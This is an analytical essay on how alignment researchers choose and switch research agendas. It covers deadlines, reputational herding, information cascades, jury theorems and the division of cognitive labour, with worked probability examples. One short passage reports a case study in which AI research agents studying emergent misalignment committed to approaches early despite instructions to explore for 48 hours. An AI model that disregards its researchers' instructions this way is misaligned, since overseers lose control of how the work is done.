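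Philosophers now use "pursuitworthiness" for whatever makes an idea worth working on. Will Fleisher argues in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022) that an idea can be worth working on because it is easy to test or suggests new experiments, even though neither feature is evidence that it is true. Jamie Shaw's *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022) draws on Feyerabend to challenge whether there can be even minimal criteria for what is worth pursuing. If nobody can predict which unpromising ideas will recover, any rule for dropping ideas will sometimes drop a good one. That is a strong reason not to forbid a line of work, but researchers can't pursue every idea in one career, so they still have to choose what to work on.

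A researcher can rationally leave a theory she still thinks is true. Suppose she is 80% confident in debate's core idea, but forty people already work on it and another month of her time would raise its chance of success by only one percentage point. If success is worth 100, her month there is worth 1. She could instead spend the month on an untried idea that has only a 5% chance of being right but that she could develop fully in that time. If success would again be worth 100, that month is worth 5, so she should pursue the second idea even though she thinks it is probably false.

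Her colleagues would learn very little from her move about whether debate works. They would be wrong to treat it as a judgment against the core idea, and she would be wrong to call the idea refuted because she had stopped working on it. But almost any new agenda "suggests new experiments", so someone who leaves for a more promising idea should at least be able to name those experiments.

### When the work has a deadline

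Many alignment researchers think their methods have to be ready before AI systems reach some dangerous level of ability. Later results may be true but useless for making those systems safe. If they are right, the value of an agenda depends on its chance of eventually succeeding, the chance that success comes in time, and what success would be worth.

Suppose a slow agenda has a 0.60 chance of eventually succeeding but needs fifteen years, while a quick one has a 0.20 chance and needs three. The researcher thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the deadline is more than fifteen years away and a 0.90 chance that it is more than three. If success on either would be worth the same, and she would contribute equally to both:

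Slow agenda: 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15

Quick agenda: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

She should move to the quick agenda, even though the slow one is three times as likely to succeed eventually and all its experiments may have gone well. The slow agenda could even be highly progressive by Lakatos's standard. If she later put the chance of having fifteen years above 0.30, she should move back. She would then have changed agendas twice because of evidence about the deadline, without any new evidence about whether either agenda works.

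The classical accounts leave out how much time is available. Lakatos says that in a powerful programme the positive heuristic, not "technologically urgent" anomalies, determines which problems scientists rationally choose. But his best examples had no deadline. Newton delayed publishing the *Principia* for more than a decade, partly because of a mathematical difficulty, and astronomers waited almost three centuries after Copernicus for instruments that could detect stellar parallax. Laudan's rule comes closer because it considers the speed of progress, but it measures that speed against rival traditions rather than the time left, so it may favour an agenda that is faster than its rivals but still too slow.

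A deadline also affects how much effort is worth spending to find out why something failed. The tests in the table might take two years, and a researcher with five years left may do better to leave without an answer. She can then say that she doesn't know whether the method or the core idea was at fault, as MIRI did about its own failed programme. Her deadline would justify stopping, but it wouldn't give anyone with more time or a quicker test a reason to think the idea wasn't worth pursuing.

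Like "AI is moving fast", "there isn't time" is too vague on its own to justify leaving an agenda. A researcher has to estimate how long the old and new agendas would take and when the deadline is likely to fall. She also has to count partial results, because a fifteen-year agenda may produce something useful after four years, or leave notes that others can use to finish it. In that case the slow agenda is worth more than 0.15. If everyone makes the same calculation and switches, and the deadline turns out to be late, the field will have plenty of quick methods but nobody who kept working on the slow one.

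## How attention and prestige move researchers

Social signals can change what researchers work on even when they provide no evidence about which agendas are good. One reason is that researchers can only join agendas they have heard of, and someone who mostly reads what colleagues share will hear a lot about some agendas and nothing about others. A student who sees an impressive demonstration may join the agenda behind it rather than an equally good one she hasn't come across.

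Career rewards can draw a researcher to a popular agenda even if she has looked at every agenda and thinks an unpopular one is best. A popular agenda has more people who might cite or review her papers or offer her a job. If her contract ends in a year, she has good reason to choose work that those people will recognise before then.

People can conform without such a reward, because they want the approval of those around them or gradually come to find the same questions interesting. As with energy saving, they may not notice this.

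Funders and mentors can redirect a field without changing anybody's opinion. If a fellowship offers ten places in interpretability and none in agent foundations, it will train ten interpretability researchers, including some who would have preferred agent foundations. The organisers may have compared the two areas carefully, or they may have found no agent foundations mentor who was available that year.

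These influences, and the reputational herding described below, would probably produce different patterns of movement. The predictions in the table are inferences from how each influence works, not findings.

| Influence | When people move | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| **Visibility** | Soon after a burst of publicity, even if it contains no new result | To the agendas they have seen most |
| **Career reward** | Before a job search or grant application, and less often once they have a secure post | To agendas that quickly yield papers others recognise |
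| **Reputational herding** | After a respected researcher has moved publicly | The same way as that researcher, including out of an agenda |
| **Conformity** | After joining a new group, or as close colleagues move | Towards the group's work, even if the wider field is going elsewhere |
| **Places from funders and mentors** | When calls open and new cohorts start | Into the listed areas, and out again if the money stops |

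Timing alone is weak evidence that prestige moved a researcher, because someone who changes agendas just after a famous laboratory's announcement may be responding to the experiments in it. The evidence is stronger when a result appears and hardly anyone changes agendas until a famous person does.

### Reputational herding

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein argued that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers and ignore substantial information of their own. Their model is about business investments, but it applies just as well to two researchers, Ruth and Sam, who are deciding whether to stay with an agenda. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets out the model's steps, which in this case would be:

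1. Ruth and Sam are each either a good judge of agendas or a poor one. Nobody knows which, including them.
2. Each privately gets a hint about whether the agenda will succeed. A poor judge's hint is noise, while a good judge's hint is usually right. If both are good judges, they get the same hint, because they are seeing part of the same truth.
3. Ruth chooses first. Her hint is bad, so she leaves.
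4. Sam sees her leave, but his own hint is good.
5. Everyone later learns whether the agenda succeeded, and colleagues revise their opinions of Ruth and Sam. Those opinions are all that the two of them care about.

Suppose each has a 0.50 chance of being a good judge, a good judge's hint is right 80% of the time, and the agenda started with even odds. If colleagues assume that Sam acts on his own hint, Bayes' rule gives the probability they will later assign to his being a good judge:

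| | Sam turns out right | Sam turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **He follows Ruth and leaves** | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| **He stays** | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The two hints cancel out, so Sam still gives the agenda even odds. At those odds, his expected reputation is about 0.56 if he leaves and only 0.33 if he stays. Two good judges would never disagree, so if he stays, colleagues will know that at least one of the pair is a poor judge. Being wrong along with Ruth hurts his reputation very little, because even good judges sometimes get a misleading hint, and when one does, the other gets it too.

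Colleagues may realise that Sam would have left whatever his hint was. They then learn nothing about him from his departure, and his reputation stays at 0.50. That is still better than the 0.33 he could expect if he stayed and they took this as a sign of a good hint. Leaving isn't a bad bet for Sam's research either, since the odds are even. Everyone else loses out, because his good hint never becomes public. A third researcher who sees two departures may count them as two pieces of evidence against the agenda, when there was one for it and one against.

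Scharfstein and Stein thought herding depended on good judges getting similar hints. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that this holds only in special cases, such as the even starting odds in the example. Suppose instead that everyone initially gives the agenda a 0.40 chance. After Ruth leaves, Sam's good hint only brings the chance back up to 0.40. Leaving is still more likely to look right in the end, so he leaves even if good judges' hints are independent. In simple cases like this one, the choices can look exactly like an information cascade, where people follow earlier choosers because their choices are evidence.

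Researchers who know their own ability may follow the crowd less. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, modelled managers with private information about how good they are and found that, with enough of it, they "anti-herd", going against others more than they should. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula, Sam would no longer ignore his hint and copy Ruth once private evidence made him more than two-thirds sure that he was a good judge. Disagreeing can then be a way to look confident, and some weaker judges will disagree for that reason, so going against the crowd can be as much about reputation as following it. If people learn how good they are as their careers go on, newcomers should follow the crowd more than established researchers do.

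### Do scientists follow large topics?

The largest measurements of topic choice come from publication records outside AI safety. In *Do scientists trace hot topics?*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2013) analysed 315,082 papers published in the American Physical Society's Physical Review journals between 1976 and 2009, which the journals had sorted under 5,472 topic codes. They defined a topic's hotness as the number of papers already on it, then checked which topics each year's new papers fell into, correcting for small topics far outnumbering large ones.

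Wei and colleagues summarised the relationship between a topic's size and the number of new papers it attracts with an exponent, α. A topic with *k* papers attracts new ones at a rate proportional to *k* raised to the power α. Size makes no difference if α is 0, while a topic ten times as large attracts ten times as many new papers if α is 1. They found values between 0.52 and 0.87, depending on the year, so a topic ten times as large attracted roughly three to seven times as many. Large topics drew more papers, but grew more slowly than small ones in proportion to their size. The exponents were near the low end of those that other researchers had measured for things like online friendships and group memberships.

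*Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly Than Physicists?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis on 389,912 physics papers, 241,751 economics papers, almost 22 million biomedical papers and several hundred thousand mathematics papers. It also compared the journals rated most highly by experts in each discipline to the other journals.

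| Discipline | α in top journals | α in other journals |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Physics | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Economics | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Biomedicine | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The high values for mathematics surprised Li and colleagues, because mathematicians often claim to choose problems for their interest or value. In every discipline, papers in top journals followed topic size less closely. Editors of these journals may prefer unusual topics, so this doesn't show that the best work avoids crowded ones. When Li and colleagues judged papers by citations instead of journal, they found no clear pattern except in mathematics, where highly cited papers tended to follow topic size slightly more closely.

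A topic may also attract many researchers because it is good. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but say they can't test it, because nobody has a good objective measure of a topic's scientific value. Ying, Venkatramanan and Chiu (2015) simulated several kinds of scholar in *Modeling and Analysis of Scholar Mobility on Scientific Landscape*, including "followers", who prefer topics that others are working on, and "experts", who recognise a topic's value and ignore its popularity. A population made up entirely of experts covered the fewest topics because they all converged on the most valuable ones, so researchers can crowd into a topic without copying each other.

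Both publication studies also count papers rather than people. A topic with a thousand papers will get more new ones partly because its existing authors, who haven't changed direction, keep writing. The studies don't measure what attracted the newcomers either. In mathematics and physics, for example, researchers in China tended more strongly to publish on topics that already had many papers than researchers in the United States, Germany or Japan did. Li and colleagues suspect the reasons are bonuses for publishing and the large share of national funding that goes to big teams. These would be examples of career rewards and funders' influence, but the study had no data on either.

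### Experiments that separate popularity from merit

One way around this problem is to let people choose among the same options with and without information about what others chose. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with music in an experiment now known as Music Lab. On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download unknown songs. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The researchers divided the rest into separate groups and showed them how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song. Every group had the same songs, so if a song became a hit in one group and failed in another, its quality could not explain the difference.

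Salganik and colleagues found that stronger social influence widened the gap between hit songs and failures and made success harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, went further and lied to participants about the songs' popularity, inverting it so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. As 12,207 people used the site, the false popularity of most songs became real over time, but the false ranking did not become real for the market as a whole. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs.

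*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) adapted the Music Lab design to research papers, with AI agents as the readers. Each agent was a separate run of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the titles and abstracts, but not the authors' names, of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and could choose any number to read in full. The 1,000 agents formed ten communities of 100. In five communities the agents chose independently, and in the other five each agent could see how many earlier members of its community had chosen each paper.

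| | Independent choices | Earlier choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that at least one agent chose, across five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Average number of papers per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Papers that made up 80% of a community's choices, on average | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Gini coefficient (higher means more unequal attention) | 0.753 | 0.844 |

Agents who could see the counts chose fewer papers, but that didn't explain the concentration, because the gap in the Gini coefficient remained when Chupilkin randomly removed choices until every community had the same total. The papers' ranking was almost the same in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.953. Most of the extra attention therefore went to papers the agents would have liked anyway, and papers that only a few would have chosen received less.

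Early luck mattered too, as Chupilkin found in a second experiment. He took twenty papers of middling popularity and created ten pairs of communities, each with ten new agents. In one community of each pair, a random half of the papers started with five fictitious selections. In the other community, the other half did. Agents chose a paper 60.00% of the time when it had the head start and 14.45% when it didn't, and the advantage appeared in all ten pairs. The papers without a head start were competing with others that had one, so a paper boosted alone might gain a different amount.

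The papers' quality can't explain that gap, because each paper appeared in both conditions. But the agents did not know that the early counts were fictitious, and could reasonably have taken five earlier selections as a sign that a paper was worth reading. The experiment therefore shows that popularity can redirect attention even when it contains no information about merit. It can't show that the agents were following fashion, because that would mean they cared about popularity beyond what they thought it indicated about a paper's merit.

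The experiment with agents is also weak evidence about human alignment researchers. The agents were runs of one model at a low reasoning setting, choosing papers that they never had to read. An alignment researcher spends years on an agenda and can test its claims before joining, so an arbitrary head start should influence her less than it did the agents. But she also has a reputation and an income to protect, which could make it influence her more. Music Lab did use people, but they were choosing songs, with little at stake. Together the experiments make it plausible that one of two equally good agendas could grow much larger because it got attention first, but they don't measure how often this happens in alignment.

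A bad start need not be permanent. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt points out that if enough people resist the crowd and choose the better option, others have a reason to follow them, and that option may eventually take the lead. This requires people to recognise the better option, which is much harder when comparing plans for supervising a system that doesn't exist yet than when comparing songs.

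### Do AI research agents narrow the topics?

Some AI agents now propose research ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas, using five ways of organising the agents and five language models. The agents started each run with five related papers and instructions to propose something new. On Tang and Yang's measure of distance in meaning, ideas in the same area were 0.554 apart on average, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. The agents' ideas were less varied than human papers in 11 of 12 scientific fields, with mathematics the exception. They were also closer to the starting papers, at a distance of 0.322, than later human papers that cited those starting papers, at 0.410.

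These agents didn't see popularity counts, so they weren't copying one another. Ideas from different models were still closer together in meaning than human papers were, so combining models didn't solve the problem. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the largest gap in variety. Newer models may do better. Distance in meaning doesn't measure quality, so a narrow set of ideas could still be good.

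Human scientists who use AI tools may be narrowing their topics too. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. As a group, they also moved towards areas with the most data. Successful scientists may be more likely to adopt AI in the first place, but to an ambitious student it looks as if choosing topics where AI works well helps a career.

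*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, depending on how they use it. This appears to conflict with the earlier finding, but both could be right, since each paper could combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a whole concentrate in fewer areas.

The evidence most closely related to alignment comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), which reports two case studies. One was on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it misbehave more widely. The agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers, having seen this in trial runs, had told them to explore for at least 48 hours before writing a paper, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough.

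## When following other researchers is rational

A researcher who changes agenda because her colleagues did may be responding to evidence. They have run experiments she hasn't, and many failed experiments go unpublished. If someone gives up a method after a year of such failures, outsiders may see only that they gave it up. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, starts from the idea that it is rational to pay attention to what others do because they may know something you don't. One of his examples is academics who choose to work on a "hot" topic.

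The case for following other researchers can be very strong. Suppose eleven colleagues have separately examined a new agenda that started with even odds of being promising, and each judges such things correctly 60% of the time. Eight join and three decline. The three who decline cancel out three who join, leaving five judgements in favour. Each of these multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so the odds that the agenda is promising rise to about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. A newcomer who is equally reliable but judges the agenda unpromising should still put the chance at about 84%, so she would probably be making a mistake if she stayed away on the strength of her own judgement.

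Her reasoning depends on five premises:

1. Her colleagues are competent, meaning that they are right about agendas more often than chance.
2. They want what she wants from the research.
3. They judged independently of one another.
4. Their choices reflect their judgements.
5. One more person would still add value.

If all five hold, she should join them unless her own evidence outweighs theirs. Each premise can fail.

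Someone can design excellent experiments and still be poor at predicting which agendas will matter, and alignment researchers get little feedback on such predictions. If the eleven colleagues were each right only 40% of the time, a majority of them would be right only about 25% of the time, and the majority of a larger group would be right even less often.

Colleagues may also be making the right choice for a different goal. If one of them left an agenda because she is preparing for the worst case, a researcher who expects milder conditions should give her departure little weight.

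A researcher's move also doesn't always reflect a judgement about the agenda. People sometimes move because a contract ended or a manager reorganised the team, and some copy others to protect their reputations. A newcomer who sees only the moves may mistake these for judgements of the agenda. The premises about independence and added value need more explanation, because they can fail even when every colleague is able, honest and devoted to the same goal.

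### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a group's judgement is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the members are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, for example, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, about 75% in a group of eleven, and about 98% in a group of 101.

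The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who don't influence one another may still not judge independently, because shared evidence, concepts or methods can lead them to the same mistake. For example, two alignment researchers on different continents may both be relying on one flawed benchmark. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that members of many expert panels lack this independence, since they all judge from a single body of evidence.

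Suppose all eleven colleagues base their judgement on the same report. There is a 70% chance that the report is sound, in which case each of them is right 75% of the time. If it is misleading, each is right only 25% of the time. Overall, each is still right 60% of the time:

0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60

But a majority of the eleven is now right only about 69% of the time, compared with 75% if they had judged independently. Even with a thousand readers of this report, the majority could not be right more than 70% of the time, because the majority of a large group is nearly always wrong when the report is misleading.

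An observer can try to rescue the theorem by taking the report as given and treating only the readers' remaining errors as independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once the observer includes enough shared causes to make independence plausible, people will usually be wrong in some of the resulting situations, as the eleven are when the report misleads them. It is therefore hard to defend independence and competence together, even though each is easy to defend separately. If a newcomer finds that her colleagues all cite one paper, she has a good reason to read it, but the number of colleagues citing it adds little evidence that it is right.

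### How two choices can start a crowd

Judgements also stop being independent when people watch each other choose. Banerjee gives the example of a hundred people choosing between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A, at 51% to 49%, and each person also has a private hint. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint for B cancels out the first person's hint, so she follows general opinion and also chooses A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have chosen A whatever her hint was. The third person and everyone after her therefore choose A too, although the hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

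This is an information cascade, a run of identical choices in which people sensibly follow earlier choosers and so stop revealing what they know themselves. Nobody in the queue cares about looking clever, which distinguishes a cascade from reputational herding. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often cascades go wrong in a simple model. Applied to researchers deciding in turn whether to join a new agenda, it has these rules:

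- The agenda is either promising or not, with even odds.
- Each researcher has a private hint that is right 60% of the time, and sees what earlier researchers chose but not their hints.
- Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first researcher follows her hint. The second can infer that hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees, he does the same, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose the agenda really is promising:

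| First hint | Second hint | Probability | What the two researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.36 | Both join |
| Good | Bad | 0.24 | Both join (0.12) or they split (0.12) |
| Bad | Good | 0.24 | Both decline (0.12) or they split (0.12) |
| Bad | Bad | 0.16 | Both decline |

Both join with probability 0.48, both decline with probability 0.28, and they split with probability 0.24. After a split, the third researcher is in the same position as the first. If both joined, the third should join even if her own hint is bad, because the first hint was certainly good and the second probably was, and together they outweigh hers. Others then can't infer her hint from her choice, so the fourth researcher faces the same decision, as does everyone after that.

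About 63% of the cascades that start with the first two researchers are correct (0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.28)). Later pairs have the same odds, so the same share of all cascades is correct. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be right 60% of the time, so watching the whole queue improves her chances by only about three percentage points. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten researchers is below one in a thousand.

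Fifty researchers who joined in a cascade are therefore no better evidence than the first two, and the agenda's chance of being promising stays at about 63%. It rose to 88% when eight out of eleven colleagues who judged separately favored the agenda. An observer who doesn't know how people chose can easily mistake the unanimous fifty for the stronger evidence.

Asking people for their reasons can help a great deal. A newcomer with a bad hint who sees two people join should put the agenda's chance at about 53%, just enough to follow them, and watching another forty people join would not change her decision. But suppose she asks the second joiner what he had found out for himself. If his own hint was good, the chance rises to 60%, and she should join with more confidence. If his hint was bad and he joined on a coin toss, it falls to 40%, and she should stay away.

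Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that if people could see one another's hints as well as their choices, the shared evidence would keep growing and they would eventually settle on the right option. In practice, conversations take time. The paper shows that even a little effort in asking is enough for wrong cascades to survive, because at some point copying the last person becomes easier than finding out why they chose as they did.

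Investigation also takes time, possibly months for an alignment agenda. In a version of the model where private hints take effort to acquire, the second person copies the first instead of investigating, and so does everyone else. The entire crowd then depends on one person's investigation. If people also see earlier choices imperfectly, those who copy are less accurate than they would have been alone, and the few who go their own way do better on average because they investigated. In the original model, by contrast, the crowd is better informed than the dissenters. So whether a dissenter deserves extra attention depends on who did the investigating.

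### Do people follow too much?

In laboratory experiments, people mostly follow others too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments in which participants saw others' earlier choices and had a private signal. Most participants failed to follow others when doing so would have been the better choice. The average person went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified doing so.

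Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a smaller bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told participants what it was. Using the true values and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions, Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors found that people chose correctly 60% of the time when they should have followed others and 92% of the time when they should have trusted their own signal. Their mistakes cost them fairly little, because their failures to follow came mostly when following was only slightly better. They still earned 87% of what perfect choices would have earned in the first situation and 93% in the second.

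In these data, half of participants went against their own signal only when the odds reached about 1.6 to 1. The newcomer with the bad hint has odds of about 1.1 to 1 in favour of following, so many people in her position would trust their own hint. That makes them slightly less likely to be right, but it reveals their hints to everyone who chooses after them, so real cascades may start later than the model predicts. However, these participants knew how reliable their signal was and had no career at stake. A researcher who is unsure how good her judgement is, and whose next job depends on colleagues, could easily follow others more than they did.

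### Promising, well rewarded or full

Even when many researchers have independently chosen the same agenda, their choice can mislead a newcomer, because she has to infer their reasons. They may think the agenda is promising, or they may have joined because companies pay for the work, as with iterative alignment. Whatever their reasons, there may now be little left for another person to do.

When many researchers work on an agenda, their number can be evidence that it is promising, but it can also mean there is less left for a newcomer to do. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* compares this to choosing between two queues. The longer queue suggests better service but also means a longer wait. While the difference in length is small, people sensibly join the longer queue. Once the difference is large enough, they should join the shorter one even if they are sure its service is worse.

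The effect on an alignment researcher can be large. Suppose agenda A has a 0.60 chance of resting on a sound idea and agenda B has a 0.30 chance. If the idea is sound, each researcher working on it has a 10% chance of finding the crucial result, independently of the others, and it only needs to be found once. A has twenty researchers and B has two. The next researcher makes a difference only if the idea is sound, everyone already there fails and she succeeds:

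Agenda A: 0.60 × 0.9²⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 0.007

Agenda B: 0.30 × 0.9² × 0.1 ≈ 0.024

She would add more than three times as much by working on B as on A, although B is half as likely to be sound. A was the better choice for the first nine people, but each person after that would have done more good on B. Seeing twenty researchers on A can't change this, because even if it convinced her that A was certainly sound, her marginal value there would rise only to about 0.012, half of what she would add to B.

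This calculation assumes that researchers search separately for the same thing, but in many agendas they also help each other by sharing code, catching mistakes and training newcomers. If working on B without this help cut her chance of success from 10% to 2%, her value there would fall to about 0.005, and A would be the better choice. An agenda might need more than fifty people if it involves a lot of engineering, or no more than five if it is a narrow theoretical question. She can't tell from the headcount alone whether an agenda needs more people, so she has to ask what the next person would do.

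Crowding did similar harm in the simulation by Ying and colleagues. An all-expert population made more progress than any other kind if it had fewer than about 150 members. Beyond that, the experts competed for what was left on the same few topics and made little progress.

Crowding also changes what an observer can learn from later choices. In an example from *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, the right option is worth 1, and each person who has already chosen an option lowers its value to the next person by 0.1. Once the right option leads its rival by more than ten people, the next person should choose the rival despite being nearly certain that it is wrong. Eventually people alternate between the two, whatever their private hints. A researcher who leaves a crowded agenda for a quiet one at this stage is responding to the crowding rather than to a newly found fault in the first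 agenda or merit in the second.

### Disagreeing with a peer

A researcher may form her own opinion and then find that an able colleague disagrees. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at assessing it. On the conciliatory view, peers who discover that they disagree should each become less confident, and perhaps meet halfway. If she gives an agenda a 0.30 chance of success and her peer gives it 0.60, both should move towards 0.45. On the steadfast view, she may keep her opinion if she in fact reasoned well from the evidence, even though her peer thinks he did too.

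The conciliatory view seems more plausible when neither peer can point to the other's mistake. But researchers on different agendas are seldom peers, because each has seen evidence the other hasn't. They should exchange that evidence first, and the halfway point between their original estimates may then be wrong. Suppose each started at even odds and raised the agenda's chance to 60% because of a different experiment. Averaging would leave both at 60%, but the two experiments together justify 69%, so both should become more confident even though they already agreed.

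Someone can treat an expert's opinion as one more piece of evidence to weigh against her own reading, or she can defer completely and set her own reading aside. Complete deference makes sense in a subject where experts soon find out when they are wrong and the layperson has almost nothing to add. Mathematicians checking a proof come close to meeting these conditions. Researchers predicting which agenda will help to control a system nobody has built are much further from meeting them. They also disagree with each other, so a newcomer can't defer to all of them.

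Many alignment researchers therefore urge newcomers to form an "inside view", a model of the problem that leads to a conclusion without relying on anyone else's authority. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024, asked respondents to answer from their own model of the world as far as possible and to avoid deferring to others. Such answers are more useful to combine, although respondents who formed their models from the same few essays will still tend to make the same mistakes.

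The advice can also do harm, because a student who thinks she must settle the field's main disputes before choosing a first project may never choose one. Experienced researchers have failed to settle them, and she will learn more about an agenda by working on it for six months than by spending that time wondering whether to start.

She can avoid this by keeping two estimates, one based only on her own evidence and one that also accounts for what others think. She should use the combined estimate to decide what to work on, since it is usually more accurate. When a colleague asks for her opinion, she should give the estimate based on her own evidence, or at least say which one she is giving. Suppose she puts an agenda at 60% on her own evidence, then raises this to 72% after seeing two people join. If she reports only the 72%, a colleague who has seen the same two people join will count them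 twice.

### Newcomers and experts

How far a researcher should defer also depends on how good her own evidence is. In the cascade example, the crowd's choice is right about 63% of the time, so anyone whose own evidence is more reliable than that should follow it instead. A newcomer whose evidence is right 55% of the time should follow the crowd even if her evidence is unfavourable, because the agenda still has a 58% chance of being promising. An expert who has spent two years testing the same method might have evidence that is right 80% of the time. If it is unfavourable, she should put the chance that the agenda is promising at only 30% and decline to join, however many others have joined.

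An expert who goes against a cascade late on can break it, because others can infer that her evidence was strong enough to outweigh the crowd's, whereas a newcomer would have joined whatever their own hint was. But an expert who chooses first can start a cascade. Suppose the first researcher's hint is right 61% of the time and everyone else's is right 60% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone will then copy her at once, so the second researcher's evidence never comes out. The crowd will be right 61% of the time, instead of the 63% it would reach if her hint were no better than theirs. The 2021 survey describes a remedy from the Talmud, which says that judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority. A research team can do the same by asking its newest members what they think of an agenda before the team leader speaks.

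An expert's authority covers only the questions her evidence bears on. Someone who has trained a hundred sparse autoencoders knows a lot about how they fail, but may know no more than a good student about whether a rival agenda will do better. She may also be reluctant to think badly of a method she spent years on. Her private evidence can still be excellent, but others should want to see it, especially when it favours her own work.

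Ying and colleagues suggest that a researcher might follow others as a fresh graduate and rely on her own judgement once she has enough knowledge and experience. This is sensible as long as she eventually makes that change. A newcomer who follows a mentor into an agenda will soon have run experiments that nobody else has seen. If she is still deferring three years later, she is ignoring evidence that her colleagues can get only from her.

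### What a follower should still check

A newcomer can reasonably join an agenda she couldn't yet defend in detail if several competent people with her goal have investigated it independently and there is useful work for her to do. She needs less assurance if the move is easy to reverse, so a three-month project requires much weaker grounds than a doctorate.

Before treating an agenda's popularity as evidence, a researcher should find out how many independent judgements it reflects. Suppose fifteen people have joined an agenda. If each had judged it independently and was right 60% of the time, the agenda would almost certainly be promising. But if nine of them followed one mentor, four were persuaded by the same paper, and two ran their own experiments, there are only about four independent judgements. That would give the agenda about an 84% chance of being promising.

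She should also look for people who investigated the agenda and decided against it, since they don't appear on any list of its researchers. If she finds two, the chance falls to about 69%. They may also tell her something the fifteen can't, such as which experiment put them off.

Finally, she should check whether the people she is relying on would have noticed if they were wrong, and write down which of their findings persuaded her. A cascade depends on so little evidence that one new public result, no stronger than a single researcher's private hint, can lead the next person to rely on her own judgment again. If the mentor's key experiment fails to replicate, fourteen colleagues may carry on as before, but she will know from her notes that much of her reason for joining is gone.

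## How sensible individual choices can narrow a field

A researcher who joins the most promising agenda may be choosing well, but if all her colleagues reason the same way, nobody works on the second most promising one. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates the problem with the chemistry of the 1780s, when Antoine Lavoisier's theory was displacing the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 until an experiment reverses the odds. If every chemist always works on the better-supported theory, they all change sides as soon as they hear the result. Each has responded correctly to the evidence, but with the odds so close, chemistry would be better off with people working on both theories.

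### Two methods and twenty chemists

Kitcher works out the mathematics for chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Each method is more likely to succeed with more people, but each extra person adds less than the one before. In one version, a method with *n* people has a *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)) chance of success, where *p* is its chance with unlimited people and *k* measures how quickly the chance approaches *p* as people join. Kitcher also assumes that the methods can't both work, so the chance that one of them succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

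Suppose *p* is 0.50 for X-rays and 0.30 for models, *k* is 0.1, and there are twenty chemists:

| On X-rays | On models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.432 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.498 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.515 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.506 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.259 |

The best split is thirteen and seven. If all twenty chemists use X-rays, the last adds only 0.007 to the chance of success, while the first person on models would add 0.029. But a chemist who wants to be on the team that finds the structure should choose X-rays, and her team's chances improve with every colleague who joins.

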